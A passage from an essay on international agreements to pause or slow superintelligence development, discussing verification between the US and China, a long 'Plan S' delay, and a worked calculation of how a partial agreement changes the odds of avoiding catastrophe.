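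The same critic would restrict advanced research to vetted people and station Chinese officials in American laboratories and American officials in Chinese ones. But if the vetted researchers found a very efficient method, both governments would know it, and each could run a superintelligence in secret. Keeping research secret exposes fewer people to a dangerous idea, but it also makes it harder for each government to know what the other is doing.

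How long to wait is a separate dispute. The scenario document also sketches a "Plan S", which aims for a delay of more than 25 years. One of the authors called it a serious proposal that might even be better than *Plan A*. Some of its supporters would use the time to make people more intelligent, so that wiser future generations could decide what to build. The author replied that more intelligent people might race faster, and expected any large rise in the population's intelligence to take at least several decades. A long halt also gives researchers more time to find the efficient method that could end the halt.

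An agreement can help even if it doesn't last. Suppose it lowers the rival hazard in the worked example from 5 to 2 percent a month, including the chance that the agreement collapses and the rival then deploys. The break-even risk falls from 12.5 to about 6 percent, the developer works for nearly 13 months instead of 8, and the chance of avoiding catastrophe rises from 75 to 84 percent. If a collapse made the rival more reckless and raised R to 70 percent, the chance of avoiding catastrophe would still be about 80 percent.

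These figures assume that the developer can see an agreement failing by the time its rival can exploit the failure. If the rival cheated secretly, the real hazard would be higher than the one used to set the risk limit. Another reader of *Plan A* observed that once both governments could run a superintelligence in secret, the agreement would survive only if each feared misalignment enough not to run one, even knowing that the other might. That takes much stronger conviction than agreeing to a pause that both sides can check.
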